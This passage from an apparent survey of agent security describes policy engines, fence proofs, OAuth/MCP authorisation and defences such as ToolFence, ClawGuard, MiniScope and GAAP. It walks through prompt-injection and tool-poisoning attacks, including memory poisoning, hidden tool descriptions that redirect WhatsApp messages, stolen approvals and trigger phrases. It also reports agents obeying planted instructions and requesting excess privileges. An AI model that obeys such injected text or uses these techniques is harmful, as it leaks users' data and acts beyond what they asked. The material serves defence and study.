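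An ablation test on Agent Security Bench with Llama 3.3 70B removed one component at a time. Without the argument checks, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Without the reviewing model, attack success stayed about the same at 4.8%, but utility under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the undefended agent's 40.1%. The first set of permissions often leaves out a step the task needs, and the reviewing model adds it.

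In a separate experiment with 285 unauthorised calls, a policy that checked only the tool let 89% through. Requiring the right source for each argument reduced this to 81%, requiring the right stage of the task reduced it to 41%, and limiting the number of uses reduced it to 1.75%. None of the four versions refused a legitimate call. The last two reductions are less impressive than they look, because the researchers had themselves added calls made at the wrong stage and repeats of used-up permissions to the set. The five calls that still got through came from one task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so no check on the source of a value could catch them.

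ToolFence's clearest weakness is still the long AgentLAB tasks, where attacks succeeded in 29.4% of cases with Qwen3-max, 38.3% with Llama and 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. Li, Cao and Xiao explain that an attacker can spread instructions over several records until a malicious step looks necessary to the task, and the reviewer may then approve a permission that is too broad. The reviewer is a model that can grant permissions, and the proposals it reads can contain arguments chosen by an attacker. IsolateGPT's hub had a similar fault. The attacks in these tests also used fixed templates or text refined in advance, so the zero on AgentDojo does not show how ToolFence would do against someone who studied its reviewer.

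### Rules that the user confirms

ClawGuard also derives rules from the request, but it shows them to the user before the agent calls any tool. The rules list permitted and forbidden commands, file paths and network destinations. The operator writes a second set of rules once, to block actions such as reading stored login keys, and the user cannot override them. During the task, ClawGuard refuses a call if any part of it matches a forbidden pattern, allows it if every part matches a permitted one, and asks the user about any other call.

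Zhao and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a summary of three blog posts saved to a reports folder. One post contains an instruction to send the user's private login key to an outside server. The misled model requests a shell command to do this, and the engine refuses because the task permits no shell commands and because the operator's rules protect the key. The summary is then saved.

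ClawGuard could add little protection against text planted in web pages and files, because the five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, already withstood at least 92.78% of these attacks without it. With its rules in place, they withstood at least 99.08%. The paper's introduction claims 100% throughout, but two of its InjecAgent results were lower.

The gains were larger when the hostile text was in a tool description or in a skill file, a package of instructions and scripts that extends an agent. The share of attacks prevented, averaged over the five models, rose from 62.1% to 89.5% on MCPTox and from 56.7% to 86.7% on a benchmark of skill files. Several of the attacks that still succeeded needed no forbidden call. One skill file told the agent to skip its review of websites about sustainable energy and give them a high score. A policy engine can't detect this, because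 the harm comes from the text the agent writes for its user.

### Withdrawing tools after hostile text arrives

If an engine only checks the arguments of tool calls, an attacker can still get the agent to make any call the rules permit. A stricter engine withdraws whole tools once the agent has read something a stranger may have written. Dongol calls this a fence.

In the simplest example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent has already looked up her account number and can fetch web pages. The email is from an attacker and contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's server with the account number in the address. Without a fence, the request goes out and the attacker reads the number. If there is a fence, the engine removes the fetch tool when the email arrives and refuses the request. Alice still gets her summary because the agent doesn't need to fetch a web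 page to write it.

The fence theorem generalises the example. Suppose that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, the engine permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call. The agent is then relatively secure whatever its plan, so it can leak only what the reference agent, which injections never mislead, could also leak.

In the proof, the misled agent differs from the reference agent only in its extra calls. The engine refuses all of them, and a refused call changes nothing that the attacker can see. The reference agent can therefore be treated as waiting during each refused call, after which both agents take the same next step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped generate the formal proofs, and the proof software Isabelle checked every one.

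The theorem has several conditions:

- **One call per injection:** each instruction the model obeys produces a single call, and only to a withdrawn tool.
- **A fixed schedule:** what the model tries to send may depend on secrets, but the moment at which it obeys may not depend on a secret or on the engine's earlier answers.
- **A fixed plan:** trusted code carries out a plan that the planner wrote before any untrusted read, and every read and call goes through the engine.
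- **Silent refusals:** the attacker cannot see which calls the engine refused.
- **A limited observer:** the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and a difference in the number of messages does not by itself count as a leak.

For an agent that runs in an endless loop, the result requires that the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions. The result also holds against an attacker who can measure the timing of messages, if the course of the plan does not depend on secrets.

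### Where the fence has to go

A plan can also include a special call that locks the sending tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three agents that differ in where they place this lock.

| Step | Late fence | Middle fence | Early fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the stranger's email | Read the stranger's email | Lock |
| 2 | Read the secret | Lock | Read the stranger's email |
| 3 | Lock | Read the secret | Read the secret |
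| What an injected call can send | The secret and anything already in memory | Anything already in memory | Nothing |

With the late fence, the model has the attacker's instruction, the secret and the sending tool all at once for a moment after step 2. With the middle fence, the agent reads the secret only after the lock, but it may have started the run with private data from an earlier session, which the model can send between steps 1 and 2. Only the early fence leaves no gap. In the running example, the assistant would have to give up sending, fetching and paying before it opens the inbox, because waiting until it opens the drive would be too late.

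Restoring tools requires just as much care. In another of Dongol's examples, an agent reads a new private report each day, and the report's arrival restores the sending tool. The previous day's hostile email is still in the context, so the model can now follow the email's instructions and sends the new report. The engine should restore tools only when it starts a fresh model session with an empty context.

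The session also has to be free of untrusted content from earlier sessions. In 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. In every later conversation, the instruction made ChatGPT send out the user's messages by including them in an image's address. A fence that treats stored memory as part of a clean session would miss this attack. If the engine counts loading the memory as an untrusted read, it withdraws the image tool again and the fence blocks the attack.

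### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only leaks. It does not rule out an injected instruction that wipes a calendar or changes a document without revealing anything to the attacker. A fence that withdraws the calendar tool would prevent the calendar wipe in practice, but the proof does not cover damage done through the remaining tools.

It also covers only agents with a plan fixed in advance. An agent that chooses each call after reading the last result, as in the basic loop described at the start, has no such plan and therefore no reference agent to compare it with. The model also excludes tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

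An injection that amounts to a small program can bypass a fence without calling any withdrawn tool. Suppose the plan reads an email and sends its text back to the sender. The injected program overwrites the variable holding the email with a secret, which the plan then sends through a call that the fence had to leave available. Dongol proves that a fence is enough against such programs only if they run in a sandbox that discards whatever they write and the engine blocks them from reading further untrusted sources.

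The test does not measure usefulness. The reference agent runs under the same policy engine, so it loses the same abilities, and an engine that refuses every call is perfectly secure by this definition. In the GitHub attack from the opening section, a fence that withdrew the right to open pull requests once the agent had read public issues would have stopped the theft of private code. But the user had asked the agent to deal with those issues, which might well have required a pull request.

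The FIDES tests provide the closest measurement of how much a fence reduces task completion. According to Dongol, a fence corresponds to FIDES's trusted-action rule with one label for the whole context. With GPT-4o, such checks roughly halved the share of tasks that the basic planner completed, even though the tested policies were somewhat looser than a fence.

### The Rule of Two

Few developers will prove a theorem about their agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a rule they can apply while sketching the design. Its example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads new mail from anyone, looks through the existing inbox and sends replies. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces the rule itself. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

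- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Email-Bot has all three. If a task requires all three, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*.

The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its third property includes any change the agent can make. It therefore covers payments and deletions, which Willison's test and the fence theorem do not. The accompanying diagram overstates the rule's protection by labelling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent that reads web pages and can email anyone has A and C but no private data, and a hostile page could still make it send fraudulent messages in the user's name.

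The rule also ignores the order of events, which matters a great deal when an engine enforces a policy on tool calls. Dongol describes an agent that first sends the user's calendar to someone and then reads a stranger's email, under a policy that allows one message per run. This agent has all three properties in one session, so it breaks the Rule of Two. But no injected message can get out, because the agent has already sent its only message before it reads any hostile text. If the agent reads the email first, an injected call can send out a private code in the one allowed message, since the policy limits the number of messages but doesn't check whether the user or an attacker caused them. The engine then refuses the reply the user wanted.

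### Approving a tool and approving a call

Human approval is Meta's answer for agents that need all three properties, and many applications rely on it. Its value depends on what the user's click permits. Dongol shows how an attacker can steal an approval that covers a tool but not its arguments:

1. The agent reads an email that contains the instruction "send the private data".
2. Alice approves a reply she wants to send. The policy engine records that the next use of the sending tool may go ahead.
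3. Before the plan sends the reply, the model obeys the email and requests a message containing the private data. The engine finds an unused approval and allows it.
4. The plan now tries to send Alice's reply. The approval is gone, so the engine refuses.

The attacker has the private data, and the person Alice was writing to has received nothing. Alice made no mistake, because the reply she approved was harmless.

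If the engine instead records the exact reply, it refuses the request in step 3 because the request does not match. Step 4 then works as Alice intended. Dongol proves that this version is secure against every injected use of the sending tool, provided the model does not obey injected instructions forever and the attacker cannot time the messages. An attacker who can time them could learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, because the injected call would then send it a step early.

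The proof assumes that the attacker cannot write to the source of the approved text. In a real assistant, however, a model often drafts the reply after reading the stranger's email. Approving the exact call then guarantees only that the message sent is the one the user saw, so security depends on whether the user notices what is wrong with it. The dialog therefore has to show every argument that matters, including hidden recipients and attachments.

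### When users approve everything

There is little published evidence that users tire of permission dialogs and stop reading them. Li, Cao and Xiao report that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, citing a March 2026 post in which Anthropic describes a mode of Claude Code that lets users skip permissions more safely. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests from a coding agent are presumably legitimate. Showing that fatigue weakens the protection would require measuring how often users approve a malicious request after a long run of harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the burden of approvals over long tasks.

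One remedy is to ask the user less often by granting permissions for a whole session, as IsolateGPT can. Calls don't use up these permissions, so an injected call can use one without leaving a missing approval for the user to notice.

ClawGuard gathers most of the decisions into one review at the start, and its tests suggest that few questions remain after that. When the researchers refused every later request for approval, the agent kept 87.4% of its original utility on average. When they allowed up to three approvals per task, it kept 95.1%. Web tasks depended on approvals most, keeping 78.5% without them and 91.7% with them. However, the researchers ran the security tests with every request refused, so the low attack rates were not measured in the same setting as the 95.1%. It is unknown how many attacks would succeed if a tired user approved three requests.

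ToolFence replaces the user with its reviewing model. In the tests with Llama on Agent Security Bench, the model reviewed 0.9 calls per task, compared with 2.8 when it had to judge every call. It reviewed fewer because ToolFence used permissions written in advance, approved some harmless local reads automatically, and reused earlier decisions. ToolFence stores only the form of a permission, such as "a payment whose recipient and amount both come from the user's request", and the engine checks the actual values each time. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when the model judged every call (7.0% against 5.1%). Fatigue does not affect the reviewing model, but unlike a person it can be misled by the same kind of text as the agent it supervises.

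A designer can also limit approval requests to the calls where the user's attention matters most. In the small policy above, the assistant asks only about invitations to other people and payments beyond the daily limit. Ordinary code decides everything else. It refuses to send the salary file, so the user never sees a dialog where they could approve the stranger's request.

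## Credentials and access to data sources

A policy engine can block only the calls that pass through it. In the running example, the mail adapter needs a key to log in to the mail service, and the key works for anyone who has it. If the adapter includes the key in an error message, the key enters the model's context, and a hostile email can make the model repeat it. Malicious code inside the adapter could also read the key directly. An attacker who has the key can then call the mail service from another computer, where the assistant's rule about permitted recipients does not apply.

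The damage then depends on what the key gives access to and how long it remains valid. Many keys give too much access. Noyan writes in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that companies typically give an agent a fixed set of credentials at setup, covering every tool its role might need.

### One request through delegated access

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without learning the password. Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarise a project brief on the drive, which the assistant has never opened. If the drive has an MCP server that complies with Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the request goes as follows.

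1. The client inside the assistant calls the drive server without a token. The server refuses and names the scope the call needs, for instance `files:read`. A scope is a named group of operations.
2. The client opens the user's browser at the authorisation server, which issues tokens for the drive. The user logs in there and agrees to let the assistant read files. The assistant never sees the password.
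3. The authorisation server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client exchanges it for an access token. The client must also present a random secret that it created before step 2, so someone who intercepts only the code cannot use it.
4. The token carries three limits: its scope, its expiry time and its audience, which is the one service that may accept it.
5. The client repeats the call with the token in a header, never in the web address. The drive server checks the limits and returns the file.
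6. The token soon expires. The client may also hold a refresh token, which gets it a new access token without another login. If the user revokes the assistant's access, the authorisation server stops issuing new tokens. An access token that is already in use may keep working until it expires, because some services check tokens without contacting the authorisation server.

Someone who steals this token can read the drive for a short time but cannot delete files or log in to the mailbox. The token's limits give much less protection against the stranger's email. The salary file and the project brief are on the same drive, so `files:read` covers both, and a model misled by the email can request either.

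*Beyond OAuth* (2026) attributes this weakness to scopes, which cover an operation but not its arguments. A scope can permit payments but cannot limit them to one payment of $100 to the electrician, so the service treats every action within the scope as equally legitimate. The paper proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific calls from the user's request. In its tests on AgentDojo, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead such a system to grant more than the user intended. According to *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026), an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry structured details of what the user is authorising. A payment service that supported it could limit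 a token to one payee and amount.

### Where to keep the keys

A company could connect the assistant to its services in three ways. The simplest is a shared service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. In this example, the account gives access to every employee's mail, files and calendar and can be used to make payments. The company could instead give each adapter its own credential, issued for one user and one service. The third option is a credential broker, which is trusted code that keeps the real credentials and attaches them to approved calls.

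The table compares the attacker's reach when a hostile email misleads the model and when malicious code takes over the calendar adapter.

| Arrangement | Reach through the misled model | Reach through the calendar adapter | What the adapter's attacker can steal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | All six operations, on any employee's data | All five operations that need a credential, on any employee's data | A key to everything |
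| One credential per adapter | All six operations, on this user's data and within each scope | This user's calendar | A calendar key that works until it expires or someone revokes it |
| Credential broker | Page fetching and whatever the user has granted for the session | This user's calendar, through the broker | A session token that only the broker accepts |

A shared account is the worst choice whether the model is misled or an adapter is compromised. It lets a misled model do things that its user could not, such as fetching a file from a colleague's private drive. Separate credentials make the biggest difference when an adapter is compromised, because malicious code in the calendar adapter has no access to the mailbox key. They do little against a misled model, because the adapters use their own keys to carry out its requests.

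*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) describes a broker that also limits what the agent can request. The agent receives a session token and attaches it to every tool call. The broker intercepts each call and checks it against the permissions the user has granted in that session. If the call is permitted, the broker replaces the session token with the user's real credential and forwards the call to the service. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent with the real credential could submit a harmless plan for approval and then carry out a different one.

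Noyan argues that an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist in its context. This is true of theft, but when a broker holds the credential, the agent can still misuse it by making a permitted request. The broker also becomes the most valuable target in the system, because an attacker who takes it over gets every credential. It should therefore be small and should never give a credential to another compartment. The OpenSSH monitor, for example, signs messages without sharing the signing key.

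### MCP's authorisation rules after July 2026

The 28 July 2026 revision of MCP tightened how clients obtain and use tokens, but authorisation remains optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the authorisation rules if they support authorisation. Local servers that exchange messages with the client through standard input and output should not, and should instead take credentials from their environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. A local server with a permanent key in those settings therefore lacks the protection of short-lived tokens.

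For implementations that do follow the rules, the main duties in the specification and in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) are these:

| Party | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Name the intended server in every token request, store tokens securely, and never send a server a token from the wrong issuer | Request only the scopes it needs |
| MCP server | Reject any token issued for another service, and never forward the client's token to a further service | State which scopes a call needs |
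| Authorisation server | Use encrypted connections, and send codes only to return addresses registered in advance | Issue short-lived access tokens |

The ban on forwarding tokens matters when a server calls another service. If the drive server fetches files from a storage company, it must use a separate token issued for that company. Otherwise the storage company could not tell whether a request came from the drive server or from someone who had stolen a client's token.

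Some of these requirements predate the revision. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* dates the rule that a token request must name the server the token is for to June 2025. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says that many implementations still omit both this step and the matching check on the server.

One of the changes listed in Model Context Protocol (2026) is aimed at mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one of a client's several authorisation servers tricks the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. Clients now record which server they expect an answer from, and if the answer names its issuer, they must compare the two before using the code. The specification only recommends that authorisation servers include their name, and if a server has not indicated that it will send its name and does not send it, the client proceeds without the check.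 The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, therefore overstates the protection when it says that the change closes an entire class of attacks. A later revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

Clients must also store separate registration details for each authorisation server and may not reuse them with another server. The revision discourages the older registration method, which let any client register itself automatically. The preferred method identifies a client by a web address where it publishes its details.

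The procedure for adding permissions to a token never removes any. If the assistant has a token for `files:read` and the user asks it to edit a document, the drive server replies that the call needs `files:write`. The client should then request a new token with both the old scopes and the new one, so that it does not lose a permission it needs for other work. A token that gains the right to edit files for one task may still have it the next day, when the user wants only a summary and the drive contains a hostile file. More generally, *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call correctly from keeping permissions minimal over their whole lifetime.

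### The dispute over handles

The July revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so a server that must keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now gives the client a handle. The client returns the handle as an ordinary argument, so it passes through the conversation, where the model can read it.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers to treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. It also recommends that a server store the data each handle refers to, such as a basket, under the user's identity, taken from the verified token, and reject a handle that anyone else presents. A stolen handle is then useless without the user's token, and a handle that an attacker plants in the conversation fails because it belongs to a different user. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that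 hostile text can plant or read a handle, and that the handle then works as a valid credential, but the guidance contradicts this for a server that implements authorisation properly.

Kale's warning does apply to servers that skip these steps, which the specification partly allows. The ban has no exceptions, but authorisation is optional, so a server may have no verified identity to check a handle against. Storing handles by user is only recommended. Kale cites an April scan by the security company Censys that found 12,520 MCP services reachable from the public internet, though this figure does not show how many accepted requests without a login. According to Kale, the US National Security Agency warned in guidance published in May 2026, before the revision, that adoption of MCP had outpaced its security model.

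Even if a system manages handles carefully, a misled agent can still use the right user's handle and token for something the user did not request. For example, a hostile web page could make the assistant check out the user's own basket, and the purchase would pass every identity check.

### Attacks on consent and discovery

The same guidance describes a confused deputy attack on proxy servers, which connect many MCP clients to an outside service under one fixed identity. After the user approves the proxy once, the outside service may leave a cookie in the browser so that it can skip its consent screen next time. An attacker registers a malicious client with the proxy and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the proxy sends its authorisation code to the attacker. The proxy can prevent this by showing its own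 consent page for each new client before it contacts the outside service.

A malicious server can also exploit how a client finds the authorisation server, because the client follows web addresses that the malicious server supplies. One could lead to an internal address where a cloud provider issues credentials to its customers' machines. The guidance recommends that clients block private addresses and check every redirect.

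None of these rules determines whether a particular tool call suits the user's request. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, from Permit.io, which sells software for such decisions, makes this point about OAuth in general. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common agent frameworks treat offering a tool to the model as if it authorised the tool's use.

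### How much excess permission agents hold

MiniScope uses OAuth scopes to work out the smallest permission a task needs. It reads each service's public documentation to find which API methods (the operations a service offers to programs) each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope places it higher in a hierarchy. A scope's name doesn't reliably indicate how much it allows. In Google Calendar, for example, the scopes for reading public events and for reading one's own events allow more methods than the scope for reading events in general.

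When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. Let x(v) be 1 if it chooses scope v and 0 if it does not, and let cost(v) be the number of methods that v allows. The problem is then to

minimise Σ cost(v) · x(v), such that for every planned call, Σ x(v) ≥ 1 over the scopes v that allow it.

Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can allow more methods than necessary. Suppose an agent plans two calls. Scope A allows the first and scope B the second, and each allows ten methods, with none in common. Scope C allows both calls and 15 methods in total. Choosing separately gives A and B, which together allow 20 methods, while the solver chooses C. Scopes often overlap in real services. In Google Calendar, an agent can get permission for 24 of the 37 methods in more than one way.

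This cost is the same for a method that deletes mail as for one that reads it, although developers can substitute their own costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes can each be sufficient without either containing the other, in which case "least privilege" does not determine which to grant.

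Zhu and colleagues applied the solver to ChatGPT and Claude connectors and found that six had requested more than their advertised tools needed.

| Connector | Methods allowed by the requested permissions | Methods allowed by the smallest sufficient permissions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
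| Claude, Google Drive | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors had permission to change or delete messages and events, although the interface offered only reading. Claude's Drive connector had the same problem through an optional scope. The scopes themselves are also broad, and even the smallest sufficient permission for Gmail allowed 32 methods. These results date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the permissions since.

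Asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well. On the researchers' invented requests, when GPT-5 chose scopes that were sufficient but excessive, they allowed 3% to 12% more methods on average than the solver's. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, allowed more than twice as many methods as the solver on tasks that involved several applications. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents also frequently pick a tool with more privileges than the task needs, and that safety training does not reliably prevent this.

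Zhu and colleagues measured permissions, delay and the number of questions to the user, but not attack success. In their example of how MiniScope protects users, a user asks for a reply to an email about a film night, and the email contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has permission only to read, so it must request full access to Gmail to delete the email, and the user can see that something is wrong. The user would get no such warning if they had already chosen "Always allow" for full access. MiniScope also doesn't stop a misled agent from making a harmful call within a granted scope, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

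Skill files can also carry excess permissions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 skill files and reported that 6,590 (just under 10%) could take actions beyond the user's task.

### Data connectors and the asking user's permissions

A data connector should return only data that the user is allowed to see and the task needs. The easiest restriction is to make the connector read-only, which stops it from deleting a calendar but doesn't keep secrets from leaking. A read-only drive connector can still fetch a salary file, which another tool can then send out.

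Databases need a tighter restriction. Some connectors let the model write its own queries in SQL, the standard database language. Suppose a shop's assistant answers customers' questions about their orders. If it can run any read-only query, a hostile product review could make it request every customer's address. The adapter can instead offer one operation, "list my orders since a date", backed by a fixed query:

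```
SELECT id, date, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = :caller AND date >= :from_date
```

The model supplies only `from_date`. The adapter takes `caller`, the customer number, from the customer's verified login and passes both values to the database separately from the query, so neither can change what the query does. If the model also supplied the customer number, hostile text could cause it to supply someone else's. The drawback is that the assistant cannot answer questions for which nobody has written a query.

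Document search can expose restricted files even without an attack. Many companies copy their files into one index, which stores short passages with their embeddings so that an assistant can find relevant text quickly. The program that builds the index usually needs access to every file. If it copies the passages but not their permissions, any employee who asks about pay can receive a passage from the salary file. The drive's own permissions are intact but don't prevent this, because the search reads only the index.

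To keep users from retrieving text they aren't allowed to see, the index must store each passage with the ID of its source document and a list of the people who may read it. The connector checks the user against that list before any text reaches the model. Telling the model to ignore forbidden passages is not enough, since they would already be in its context. The stored list can also be out of date. If a manager removes Ana's access to a document at noon and the index updates at midnight, she can still search the document until then, unless the connector also checks the drive's current permissions before it returns a passage.

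A company that serves several customers from one index faces the same risk on a larger scale, because one query without a customer filter can expose everyone's documents. Separate indexes with separate credentials cost more to run, but a forgotten filter then exposes only one customer's data. Shared caches can undo this separation. MCP's July revision therefore requires servers to mark certain results, including the contents of resources, as public or private. Shared caches must not store private results, but a server that marks a private document as public still creates a leak.

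### Permissions for individual pieces of data

Scopes and document permissions control what an agent may read, but not where each piece of data may go afterwards. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, a system designed to control where data goes. GAAP keeps private data away from the model by default and asks the user which outside party may receive each item.

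In one example of how GAAP works, a user asks the agent to check in for a flight. The model writes a plan in a small, purpose-built language. The plan refers to the user's date of birth by name, and GAAP's interpreter, which is ordinary code, fetches the value from a private database. Before sending the value to the airline, the interpreter checks a second database for permission to share the date of birth with that airline. If there is none, it asks the user and can save the answer for later tasks.

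GAAP also treats the model's provider as an outside party. If the model needs to read a private file before planning its next steps, the user must first allow that disclosure. Everything the new plan sends then carries the file's label. GAAP does not protect the text of the user's request, so users must keep private details out of it.

A third database records what each service has already received. Suppose the user later asks the agent to email the airline's confirmation to a friend. The confirmation may contain the passport number that the agent gave the airline at check-in. GAAP finds the earlier disclosure in this database, adds the passport number to the confirmation's labels, and checks whether the friend may receive it. By default, GAAP assumes that a service could return anything it has received. Short descriptions of each tool make the labels more precise, for example by stating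 that the airline never returns a password. Someone trustworthy has to check these descriptions, because a wrong one could remove a label that the data needs.

GAAP also labels calls according to the private data that determined whether they ran, which addresses the leaks through branching that FIDES permits. When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with a labelled error message, so an attacker cannot learn a secret by observing the refusal.

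Stanley and colleagues tested GAAP with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, using 20 tasks, 48 tools and seven kinds of attack meant to disclose private data. No attack succeeded against GAAP. All seven kinds succeeded on at least some tasks against an unprotected agent, as did five against an agent supervised by a second model and five against Conseca, in which an isolated model writes the policy. The results show that GAAP enforces a user's decisions. They don't show whether users would make good decisions, because the researchers mostly supplied the permissions in advance.

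The system completed two fewer of the 20 tasks than the unprotected agent. It performed about as well on AgentDojo and 10% worse on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require unexpected steps. For both public benchmarks, the researchers assumed that the user approved every disclosure. Tasks in these benchmarks averaged 188 seconds, compared with 28 without protection, mainly because the model writes long plans with branches that never run.

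In the running example, GAAP would request approval before sending the salary file to the stranger's address, and a refusal would keep the file private no matter how badly the email had misled the model. But GAAP protects only confidentiality, so the same email could still make the agent wipe the calendar.

Over 100 tasks, GAAP asked the user an average of 1.5 questions per task when it could reuse earlier answers and 3.8 when it could not. Conseca asked 0.2 because it often let its model decide that a disclosure was safe. Reusing answers reduces the number of questions, but it leaves permissions in place that a later attack can use. Once the user has allowed the agent to send the salary file to an accountant, a hostile email can make the agent send it to the accountant again without asking the user.

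## Tool adapters that are malicious or change after installation

A developer who writes all six of the running example's tools needs to trust only their own code. If the tools come from six suppliers, the assistant depends on each supplier for code that may hold a key to the user's account, a description that the model reads, and updates that can replace both. Modular design makes adapters easy to add, and each new adapter can bring a new supplier. Most of the checks described so far assume that a tool behaves as described.

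A hostile supplier can hide instructions in a tool's description, change the description or the tool's behaviour after the user has approved it, or ship hostile code. Running an adapter in its own container limits what hostile code can do, but it doesn't contain a hostile description. Suppose the user adds a weather adapter whose container has no access to mail or files. Hostile code in the adapter can misuse only what the container holds. But when the host lists the available tools, it puts the adapter's description in the same context as the descriptions of the mail and payment tools. A hostile description can then steer all six operations, much as QuickRide's description steered IsolateGPT's planner.

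### How a trivia tool redirected WhatsApp messages

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates an attack that combines a hidden instruction with a later change. The user has connected an agent to a trusted adapter that reads and sends WhatsApp messages, and then adds a second adapter that offers a random fact of the day.

1. At installation, the second adapter has a harmless one-line description, and the user approves it.
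2. The second time the adapter starts, it supplies a different description. The client does not notify the user.
3. The new description contains an instruction about the other adapter. Whenever the agent sends a WhatsApp message, it should use the attacker's number and include the user's earlier messages.
4. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model follows the instruction and calls the trusted adapter with the altered arguments.

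Invariant Labs points out that sandboxing the hostile adapter would not help, because the agent never calls it and the two adapters never communicate.

Cursor, the coding editor used in the test, asked the user to confirm the message. But the dialog showed only a phone number and what looked like a short greeting, because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen messages out of view. A policy engine like the one in the running example would have refused the call, since the attacker's number was not in the user's contacts.

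The researchers then tried the attack without a hostile adapter, by sending the user a WhatsApp message that contained similar instructions. The attack leaked the user's contacts, but only after the researchers made the message imitate the format in which the adapter lists chats. They suggest that models may give less weight to tool results than to tool descriptions.

A hostile tool description can also stay inactive until a trigger appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes an attack in which the model forwards the whole conversation when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". An attacker could instead choose a trigger that appears only in valuable conversations, such as text in the format of a secret key.

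### How often models obey a poisoned description

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of attack, called tool poisoning, on a larger scale. It uses 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and 1,348 test cases written with the help of language models. Each case pairs a harmless request with a poisoned tool, whose description appears in the model's instructions beside those of the server's genuine tools. An attack succeeds if the model calls a genuine tool to carry out the harmful action.

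The cases follow three templates. The most effective changes an argument in a call that the user wants, as in the WhatsApp attack, and succeeded 46.7% of the time on average. In the second, the poisoned tool offers what the user asked for, such as the current time, but its description includes an instruction to read a private key file first. This succeeded in 36.7% of cases. In the third, which succeeded in 26.7%, the poisoned tool is presented as a background check that applies to every file operation.

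Across 20 model settings, the attack success rate ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14B with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini, with a mean of 36.5%. Turning on reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points for all four sizes of Qwen3. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their evidence is stronger for reasoning than for size. With reasoning on, the attacks succeeded less often against Qwen3-14B (27.1%) than against the smaller Qwen3-8B (41.8%).

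Models rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at under 3%. When an attack failed, the model had usually ignored the planted text, but in 18.9% of failures it tried to call the poisoned tool itself. Although the benchmark counts these calls as failed attacks, calling a real hostile adapter would send the user's data to the attacker's code.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their individual scores are out of date. But about 38% of MCPTox attacks also succeeded against the newer, undefended models in ClawGuard's tests and against Qwen3-max in ToolFence's. The set-ups may differ, so the similar averages don't show that models have made no progress, but they do suggest that designers cannot wait for better models to solve the problem.

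In the original study, almost none of InjecAgent's malicious instructions worked on Qwen3-8B when the researchers moved them into tool descriptions. The instructions specify an action but not when to take it, and the model did not follow them when they appeared among other descriptions. A defence's good result on InjecAgent is therefore little evidence that it protects against poisoned tool descriptions.

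### Hostile code and the dispute over local servers

Malicious code in a tool can do harm on its own, but it can do more if the model is tricked into helping. Willison gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers and also accepts a piece of text. Its description contains an instruction for the model to read a private file and pass the contents as that text. The tool's code then sends the text to an outside server. Since adding numbers doesn't require a network, the tool could run in a container without network access, which would block the last step.

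A malicious server may also attack the program that connects to it. *MCPSecBench* (2025) includes a test with mcp-remote, a client that had a flaw that let a malicious server run commands on the user's machine.

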